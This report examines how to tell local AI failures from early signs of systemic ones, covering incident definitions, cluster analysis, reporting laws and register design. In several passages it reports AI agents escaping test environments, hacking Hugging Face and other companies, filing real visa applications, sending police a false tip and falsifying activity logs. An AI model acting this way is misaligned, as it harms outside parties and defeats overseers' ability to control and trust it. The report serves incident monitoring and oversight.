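# Telling Local AI Failures from Early Signs of Systemic Ones

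## What makes a failure local or systemic

Public databases, regulators and AI developers collect reports of AI systems failing in ordinary use. Most of these failures concern only the organisation that runs the system, but a few are the first visible sign of a problem that reaches many organisations. People reading the reports have to tell the two apart, usually early and with little information.

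Suppose a monitoring body receives two reports on the same day. A hospital's AI scheduler has double-booked an operating theatre and cancelled a morning of outpatient appointments. In another country, a bank's chatbot has falsely told customers that the bank had frozen their accounts. Both systems had run without trouble for months. Both organisations have switched them off, and neither knows what went wrong.

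On that first day, both reports describe a system that used to work but began giving wrong answers for unknown reasons. The failures may be unrelated and need separate repairs. For example, the hospital may have moved to a new calendar format over the weekend, while the bank left an outdated policy page where its chatbot could read it. Or both products may run on the same language model, which its supplier changed on Monday night for several hundred other customers as well. To tell which happened, a monitor would need to know which model and version each product uses, what changed in the days before, who else uses the same parts, and whether any data passed between the two organisations, directly or through someone else. It would also help to know how many such reports arrive in a normal week and how heavily people use the two products. A first report from either organisation would probably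 contain little of this information.

### Incidents and near misses

Several later schemes build on the definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property, so a patient who gets worse while waiting and a customer who misses a payment would both qualify.

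A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, as when a nurse spots the double booking before any patient is on the operating table. The OECD includes near misses in a wider category, "AI hazard", which also covers risks that have not yet produced any event. Near misses matter to a monitor because a fault in a widely used component can cause many of them before it hurts anyone.

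Other uses of "incident" differ enough to cause confusion. In aviation, as Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and becomes an "accident" only if it burns someone. An aviation incident is therefore roughly what the OECD calls a near miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions now in use for AI and found the same split. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes both alleged harms and near harms, while the EU AI Act's term "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened, so adding counts from the two combines different things. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether harm by one model in many separate deployments is one incident or many. This matters for systemic failures because the same event could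 appear in a register as a single entry or as a sudden cluster of entries.

### Local and systemic failures

The OECD paper defines neither "local" nor "systemic". It lists severity and geographic scale as separate dimensions of harm, and says that even an AI disaster may be "immediate and localised". A local failure is one whose cause and effects stay within one product, organisation, sector or region. A systemic failure reaches many organisations or sectors because the failures share a cause or because one sets off the next. The amount of harm does not determine whether a failure is local or systemic.

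Widespread harm therefore need not be systemic. If forty hospitals have trouble with their schedulers in one year, each with a different product and for a different reason, the national total may worry a health ministry, but repairing one scheduler would not fix the other thirty-nine. A single popular product can also do harm on a very large scale. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put the chatbot Grok's peak output at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. The victims were people far outside the company, so the effects were hardly local, but the images came from one company's product, and no other organisation's system had to fail to produce them.

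A systemic failure can also be narrow. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that assesses cyber events, rated the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op a "systemic event" with "narrow and deep" effects. TechRadar's *M&S and Co-op hacks publicly defined as a single attack* reports that the Centre estimated the cost to the two firms at £270 million to £440 million, and that suppliers, partners and service providers also suffered.

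The judgement is harder still because a fault that many organisations share may appear in only one of them at first. The supplier may release a change in stages, only an unusual request may trigger the fault, or one customer may watch its system more closely than the rest. Faults can also go unnoticed for months. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Microsoft traced part of its worldwide outage of 11 November 2026 to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to deploy over the summer. AI products can share hidden faults too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "model monoculture" for AI agents (systems that plan and act in several steps) that share a base model, a training history or a prompt and so have the same blind spots. The hospital's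 scheduler might run into such a blind spot in March and the bank's chatbot in June, so calling a failure local implies that the organisations that have not reported one do not share the fault.

### Four explanations of a cluster

Several incidents close together in time, place or kind form a cluster. *Lesson 6*, a training text for disease outbreak investigators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses "cluster" for any group of cases, whether or not there are more than usual, and "outbreak" only when there are more than expected. Four cancers in one neighbourhood may disturb the residents but be normal for a population of that size. Judging whether a cluster is unusual takes two figures, the baseline and the exposure. The baseline is the number of incidents expected in a period if nothing has changed. Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, such as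 miles driven or conversations held.

A cluster of failures can arise by chance, from more use or more reporting, from a shared cause, or because one failure causes another. The week of 11 to 17 November 2026 has an example of each. Failures that week hit Microsoft's email, the US air traffic network, United Airlines, payments at JPMorgan Chase, Apple's App Store, Marriott's website and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody has shown that a malfunctioning AI system caused any of them, but the same reasoning applies to AI incidents.

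**Chance.** Unrelated failures sometimes cluster. If a monitor receives an average of four independent reports of one kind of failure a month, about one month in twenty will bring eight or more. Someone who follows twenty such kinds of failure should expect one of these doublings every month. Several of the November failures look unrelated. Flights stopped because work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Chance is a more likely explanation when the causes differ on inspection, the count is within the usual range and the following weeks return to normal. Such failures need little more than separate repairs and a good record, in case a later incident suggests a common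 cause.

Incident counts can rise because of **more use or more reporting**, even when a product fails no more often. Americans sent nearly 6 million problem reports to the outage tracker Downdetector in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, but the preceding 30 days had brought three major outages, fewer than the typical five (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). Each report counts a person who noticed a problem, so one failure in a product with a vast number of users can produce more reports than a dozen failures in smaller ones. The CDC lists other reasons case counts can rise when a disease has not become more common: a new reporting procedure, a wider case definition, public attention, better diagnosis, or a jump in population, as in a resort town in season. Similarly, an AI company that doubles its customers should expect about twice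 the complaints. This explanation fits best when incidents rise in proportion to use, or when the rise begins with a news story or a new reporting form and includes old events that people had not bothered to report. The response is to correct the count for these changes before looking for a new fault. Even if the failure rate has not changed, twice the use still means twice the harm.

Failures in several places can have **a shared cause**, such as one fault, component, supplier or pressure, without any of them causing another. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to security patching. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and some systems did "not come back up" after the resulting rush to update. Clayton also told Congress that the November outages were separate. Both statements can be true,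 because whether failures share a cause depends on how far back one looks. Organisations that installed different patches on different machines may all have been hurrying for the same reason.

A factor that the affected organisations share and similar, unaffected ones lack is evidence of a shared cause, particularly if the failures began soon after that factor changed. When the cause is a shared component, the response is to repair it at the source and warn everyone who has it, including those who have noticed no problems. A shared pressure is harder to deal with because there is no component to withdraw.

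**Transmission** occurs when one failure causes another. JPMorgan Chase's bug delayed transactions that involved other banks, whose own software may have been working correctly. Reid and colleagues describe how one AI agent can accept another's wrong output as valid and pass it on, often with broader consequences at each step. In the invented case, the hospital's scheduler might send a false count of free beds to an ambulance service, whose own AI system then dispatches patients to a full ward. The signs of transmission are that failures follow one another along lines of communication and reach organisations that do not have the suspect component. It makes sense to cut or filter those lines first, even before anyone knows the original cause, because repairing the first system will not help if the second is already passing the error to a third. How far the failures spread depends on the reproduction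 number, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

Shared causes and transmission are easy to confuse, since both produce several failures within a short time. Engineers faced this problem long before AI. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, in *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, treat the two as separate mechanisms that can operate in one system and need different barriers. Their simplest example has two components and two settings, both 0.1. One setting is the share of failures that come from a common cause, and the other is the chance that a failure of the first component brings down the second. Setting either to zero does not change the other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction for fleets of agents, using mathematics from finance. In that analysis, a common shock does not average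 out across a larger fleet, whereas contagion between agents has a sharp threshold that depends on how far the operator separates the agents into groups and how much the agents differ.

More than one explanation can apply to the same cluster, so a monitor may have to explain different parts of it differently. A chance cluster can attract press attention, which brings in more reports. Many agents can also respond to one signal in the same way at the same moment, which looks like transmission even though none of them has influenced another. Their combined reaction may then overload a service that others depend on, and from there the failure does spread.

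### False alarms and misses

A monitor can misjudge a failure in two ways. A false alarm treats a local failure as the start of a systemic one. For example, the monitor warns several hundred users of the shared model and some of them switch it off, but the hospital's problem turns out to have come from its own calendar. A miss treats the start of a systemic failure as local, as when the monitor closes both files while the supplier's faulty change keeps reaching other customers. The two errors harm different people, and seldom to the same degree. Given the same evidence, a monitor who warns on weaker grounds will miss fewer systemic failures but raise more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to gather.

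The harm may grow while people wait for proof that a failure is systemic. The most convincing proof would be more failures in more places, which the inquiry is meant to prevent. The evidence is also scattered. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of a single problem may lie with partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, none of which sees all of them.

Rules that require certainty tend to miss cases they should catch. Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents and several variants through a set of escalation criteria, and used the results to examine existing law. A rule that requires confirmed harm can fail in cases such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the developer may see the theft but not what the thief does next. A rule that considers incidents one at a time overlooks harm that builds up from many small ones.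 Other fields have rules that address both problems. The World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, and EU finance rules require firms to group computing incidents that have the same root cause.

Disease investigators work under similar pressure. CDC asks them to be "quick and clean". It notes that control measures in principle follow a confirmed hypothesis, but that investigators usually begin them as soon as they know the source and how the disease spreads. Even one case may justify a response if the disease is severe or could spread.

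A judgement made this early has to stay open to revision. Clayton prefaced the finding that the November outages were separate with "Based on what we know today", and a week later Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". The Cyber Monitoring Centre classed the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event because of their timing, the similar methods and the likelihood of a single attacker. A third retailer, Harrods, was attacked at about the same time, and the same group claimed responsibility. The Centre left Harrods out for the time being because it knew too little about the cause and the impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*.

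## Which failures are reported, and to whom

A monitor can compare only the failures that somebody has reported. Some reports come from journalists, whose stories end up in public databases, and others come from companies that are legally required to notify an authority. Both routes are more likely to capture large, visible harm, but a fault shared by many organisations may first cause incidents too small for journalists to cover or for companies to have to report.

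### Collections built from the news

Members of the public send the AI Incident Database news stories about AI systems that caused harm, and its editors combine stories about the same event into a single entry. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that journalists cover only some incidents and that only some of this coverage reaches the database. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which draws on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Atherton attributes part of the recent growth to closer press scrutiny.

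The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan the news, so nobody has to submit a story. Help Net Security reports that the monitor's monthly count was 435 at the start of 2026 and averaged above 300 over the preceding months. At that pace, the monitor counts as many events in five weeks as the AI Incident Database does in a year. Both start from news reports, so most of the gap probably comes from how they select and group stories. The OECD also counts hazards, which include near misses. A chart that switched from one series to the other would show a large jump caused by the change of source.

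OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news stories from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some shares rise, some fall and some come and go. This is a good way to study press attention, but a theme's share can fall even as its incidents increase, if coverage of another theme grows faster.

News collections over-represent well-known companies and harms that make a good story. Since 2023 the AI Incident Database has had more entries about deepfake video than about autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined, and it has few details about the technology behind many of them. Booth found that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton's explanation is that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, the press names Meta but not the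 tool that made the scam. A monitor needs the tool's name to check whether incidents share a cause.

Slow harms, such as the gradual loss of privacy, also tend to go unreported in the news, because no single day's events seem worth an article. Most failures inside organisations tend to go unreported too. A local paper might cover a morning of cancelled hospital appointments, but it probably wouldn't mention the language model inside the scheduler. It would not cover a double booking that a nurse spotted in time.

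### What the laws require

Company reports could fill some of these gaps, since a developer can see its own logs. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027.

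| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority where the incident happened | The authority informs the European Commission; no duty to publish |
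| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to an appropriate public authority | The office may share reports within government and publishes an anonymised annual summary |
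| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | Annual reports by the office |

Both European duties apply to "serious incidents". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) gives the definition as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that several of these terms are vague. The European Commission (2025) confirmed in draft guidance on Article 73 that the Act creates no duty to report ordinary "incidents", a word it leaves undefined. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft treats misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions.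 A malfunction still has to lead to one of the listed harms to count as a serious incident.

Article 73 has one rule about patterns, which gives providers two days to report a "widespread infringement". This includes unlawful conduct with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three EU countries. If three unrelated companies built the same faulty model into their products, the rule would probably not cover the fault, because each company is a separate operator.

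Hunton gives August 2026 as the starting date of Article 73, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so a provider should check which date applies to its product. Where the duty applies, a company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

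Article 55 covers developers of large models, not companies that build products with them. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, says the code's ninth commitment is for developers to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, and to take corrective action. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches, a difference that became important in 2026.

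California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower still. SB 53 covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if these result in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying.

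The law firm ZwillGen explains that all frontier developers must report these incidents, although some of the law's other duties apply only to the largest developers. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, encourages but does not require reports about less powerful models. The public can also submit reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review the rest.

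The office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Outsiders cannot obtain the report through a public records request, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators may receive a redacted copy. Everyone can see the annual summary, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes as anonymised and aggregated. An editor at a public database could use the summary to check a total, but it would not help much in deciding whether two incidents involved the same model.

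New York and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A shorter deadline has no effect on events that nobody has to report. It also doesn't help with failures the developer hasn't noticed. California's 15-day deadline, for instance, runs from discovery.

### The federal steps of October 2026

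No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, but in October 2026 the White House began demanding such reports. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It has also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, a few days after responding to the disclosure, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in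 charge of designing the reporting process.

Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, then published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. The paper uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a "control incident" as an event whose primary cause is an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Actions induced by an attacker do not qualify. An event can count even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

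This threshold is much lower than those in the state laws. It covers events during development and testing, and does not require a death or injury. According to Hoefer, the agencies also want reports of near misses, because a series of them can show which controls repeatedly come close to failing, whereas an accident shows one way controls failed. But the practices are voluntary, while the state laws are binding.

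### The Hugging Face incident as a test

Critics of these laws argue that high thresholds exclude from reporting the small early events that would reveal a pattern, and that the remaining reports go to separate recipients who cannot combine them. This criticism could be tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

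Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). That is a plausible reading of the statute. The deception clause comes closest to applying because the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, but it also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. The other clauses require death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody had died or been injured.

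The outcome in Europe was different, though it is unclear whether the law was the reason. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out that the hack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, and that the Commission guidance adding cybersecurity breaches is not binding. By contrast, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. A monitor should not depend on how this open legal question is resolved, or on every company choosing to report in doubtful cases.

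Some evidence also suggests that smaller warnings came first. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, and Reuters later tied its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. Mission Local noted that SB 53 did not cover that event either. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack, other developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents of their own. A shared report in May might have started those searches about two months earlier, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the later hack.

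The 2026 cases also support the complaint about separate recipients. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but when an agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police in early October about a false tip that one of its models had sent them in July. None of these recipients had an obvious way to find the other reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, observes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators,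 with existing reporting duties contributing little.

An invented example gives a rough idea of how large each problem is. Suppose a faulty model update causes forty failures at forty companies in one month, and each has a one-in-fifty chance of being serious enough to report. The chance that no authority receives any report is then 45% (0.98 to the power of 40). The chance of at least two reports, the minimum for a cluster, is about 19%. If each report is equally likely to go to either of two authorities that do not share reports, the chance that at least one of them receives two or more falls to about 12%. In this example, the reporting threshold reduces the chance of seeing a cluster much more than the split between authorities does. If companies reported all forty failures, even ten separate authorities would receive four each on average, though each would have to identify those four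 among unrelated reports.

The hospital and bank failures would probably go unreported. Cancelled outpatient appointments may not seriously harm anyone's health, and false messages about frozen accounts may not seriously harm anyone's property. Neither event involves the death, injury or catastrophe that SB 53 covers.

### The case against low thresholds

With lower thresholds, an office with a small staff could spend its time on trivial reports and overlook the one that needs urgent action. Defending the present thresholds, a spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 is not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. The number of reports also depends on how a rule defines an incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a badly written rule could count each agent separately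 and turn that single event into 700 reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, includes the triage of incident information among the design choices that California still has to make.

The argument from volume is strongest if every report triggers an investigation. A short notice that software can sort and compare takes much less work to handle, and the OECD monitor already processes several hundred news events a month this way. But journalists judged those events worth covering. There could be far more near misses inside a large developer, and no public figure shows how many.

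Getting candid reports is the harder problem. Hoefer argues that a useful report may set out what failed, which safeguards fell short, and what engineers knew at the time. Plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors could use the same details to establish what a company knew and when. A broad duty could therefore produce many uninformative reports, with companies reporting every doubtful event to avoid fines and their lawyers, fearing lawsuits, removing whatever would explain it. Even compliance with the existing narrow duties is in doubt. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

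### Proposals for reform

Most proposals would collect smaller events without treating each one as a scandal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries. It discusses thresholds for mandatory reporting and voluntary channels as parts of one system, and whether reports should go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency. American aviation shows why the recipient matters. Pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to suspend their licences.

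GovAI would go further and legally require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes would bring cases like Hugging Face within the rules without anyone having to establish how much harm they did. The brief limits the workload by reserving independent investigations for sufficiently serious events. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry. EU law does not currently require developers to share such lessons routinely.

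To encourage companies to report early and honestly, GovAI suggests pilot schemes for "safe harbours", which protect them from some legal consequences when they do. The idea predates the 2026 incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed legal protection for companies that take part in a reporting framework, and also a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Legal protection may make it harder for people harmed by an AI system to obtain redress. A narrow version might prevent the authorities from using the report itself against the company, while leaving the company liable for the harm.

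The US government may already be trying something similar. In November, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported that the Super Intelligence Force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily. The article is a news item on a software vendor's website and relies on an unnamed official. If the account is right, the task force moved from threats to incentives within about five weeks. Protection from federal agencies would not by itself stop a private lawsuit, so the lawyers' worry would remain.

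OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, called in August for California to amend it "to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, is more concerned with where information goes. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notification of "actionable information to the right sets of actors".

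Getting reports to one place will remain difficult in the United States. California can accept compliance with a designated federal reporting standard in place of its own, which would spare companies a duplicate report. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three competing frontier AI bills in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws. New federal rules could therefore add a recipient without removing any. The authorities would need an agreement to exchange reports, and companies would need legal assurance about how each authority may use them.

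Matias and Zhang object to the focus on developers of the largest models, which most of the other proposals keep. New York's law selects models by the money and computing power spent training them, but these are poor indicators of how much autonomy an agent has or which tools it can use. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it usually cannot observe what happens to the copies. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain from developer to user, with common standards and a system that makes reports easy to file. In the invented case, the hospital knows about the double booking and the supplier knows what it changed on Monday night, but none of these laws requires them to send those two facts to the same place.

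## Recording incidents so that related ones can be found

Even if the hospital and the bank report their failures, a register that files incidents by sector and type of harm would put one report under health and the other under finance, and probably nobody would read them together. To find both, a search needs a detail that both records contain, such as the language model the two products use.

### The fields that link records

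The most obvious detail for linking incidents is the model and its exact version, because a supplier can change a model without renaming it. The provider, which supplies the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it, need separate fields, since one provider may serve hundreds of deployers. A record should also name the suppliers of data and tools, because two products with different models may take exchange rates from the same feed or use the same software to read scanned forms. It should also name whoever built the environment in which the system ran. If one contractor prepares test environments for three developers and leaves an internet connection open in each, three unrelated models could get out of those environments for the same reason.

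The record must list the date of the event separately from the date of the report. A faulty update may cause failures at five companies in one week, while their reports arrive over the next three months. The record should also describe how the failure happened. "Wrong dose" describes a harm specific to health care, but "software dropped the decimal point from a scanned form" could match a failure at a customs office. Finally, the recorder needs to mark how sure they are of each entry, because a version number from the supplier's log is more reliable than a journalist's guess.

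As Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases seldom hold this much detail.

### What existing forms ask for

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a common format for incident reports in all countries. Its design began with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes. The format keeps the 10 that appeared in at least three of the schemes and adds 19 others to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. None of the seven specifically requires the model, the companies involved or the date.

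| Linking field | OECD framework | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Optional | Product or model, when known; many older records lack it |
| Provider and deployer | Optional, in one combined field | Separate fields |
| Data and tool suppliers | No field for suppliers; optional question about training data | No separate field, but editors can list them as "implicated systems" |
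| Builder of the test or operating environment | No field | No field |
| Date of the event | Optional | Yes, with substitutes when unknown |
| Date of the report | Not among the criteria | Publication date of each source |
| How the failure worked | Broad category mandatory, details optional | Short description; technical causes for a minority of incidents |
| Certainty of each entry | No field | "Known" or "potential", for the same minority |

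The AI Incident Database also hosts classification schemes, which it calls taxonomies. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has 70 criteria and concentrates on harm. Another, called Goals, Methods and Failures, has 18 criteria and covers technical causes. In principle, the two supply much of what the basic record lacks. But in 2024, editors had applied the CSET scheme to only 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents and the other to 188, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). A search by technical cause would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the collection. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy yet covered the whole database.

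MIT's AI Incident Tracker now uses a language model to classify the database's reports and shows a confidence level for each classification. This saves a lot of work, but it cannot fill in a model name that the original report left out.

The European Commission's draft form identifies a product precisely, with fields for its EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version. However, the hospital's scheduler and the bank's chatbot would have different numbers even if they ran on the same model, so a monitor would still need a list of each product's parts. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that records some of those parts. It requires the model's name and version and includes questions about external tools and other systems, but reporters enter the tools in a free-text box, which makes incidents harder to sort by tool. Reporters also mark the start, detection and end dates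 as known, estimated or unknown.

Recorders also need a consistent way to handle missing information. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. Under these rules, editors should avoid listing an "Unknown" developer, because the label distorts totals by grouping incidents that have only a missing name in common. But an empty field might mean that nobody looked. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, mark each detail that the source does not establish. A register can avoid both problems by storing "unknown" as the status of a field and never as the name of a company.

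### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the AI Incident Database had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet harmed anyone, such as research showing that small changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) put these reports in a separate category called "issues", defined as alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. "Incident" still covers alleged harms and near harms. Recording the two separately prevents a series of research papers from being mistaken for a series of accidents. Kumar and colleagues include demonstrated weaknesses in their registry of AI agents, and only 184 of its 487 records involve harm to a real party.

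The boundary excludes some early warnings. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, Atherton and McGregor would usually not count this as a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. The same fault could exist in robots whose safeguard fails.

A "variant" is a further incident that involves the same system as a known one and has similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to produce a steep rise in incidents, too many for editors to research individually. Variants would let editors record repeats and also build up large sets of harmful cases for safety testing. The category works best for one product that keeps failing in the same way. It would not connect the hospital and bank incidents, because their harms differ, even if one model update had caused both. Editors can instead mark such records as "related incidents", which does not imply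 a common cause.

The categories do not solve the counting problem raised earlier. Recording repeated failures as one incident hides how many there were, while recording one event as several makes it look like a cluster. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found a risk of both errors in current data. The OECD's monitor groups news stories within a rolling four-day window, so it may count an article published a week after the event as a second incident. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one entry can cover hundreds of harms.

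Mengesha and colleagues searched that database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that the 2024 entries covered two harmful conversations, and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 entries included three composite stories, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so part of the increase reflects a company publishing a large number. A register that stores the estimated number of harms with each entry would at least make such a jump easy to explain.

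Merging duplicates takes judgement and can change totals. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source. They looked for matching identifiers, shared quotations, the same vendor and date, and similar titles, and a curator then reviewed every proposed match. Had they not merged the 115 duplicates they found, their total would have been 24% higher. Each remaining record has a permanent number, and the registry keeps every merge decision so that others can check it.

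Sometimes both a broad record and a narrow one are useful. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a single fake video within it, if the video has its own date, victim or consequences. Anyone counting incidents then has to count either the broad records or the narrow ones, to avoid counting the video twice.

Duplicate reports can also add information. In the US aviation authority's wildlife collision records, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and extra details for another 7% that other people had reported, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. With AI, a customer may report the harm and a supplier may report the component involved, so an editor who merges their reports should keep the details from both.

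Software can help find duplicate reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that rank existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, using 3,805 reports and 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Using full descriptions as well as titles improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. These programs are meant to match accounts of the same event. A double-booked operating theatre and a false message about a bank account have little text in common, so connecting them would still depend on the linking fields.

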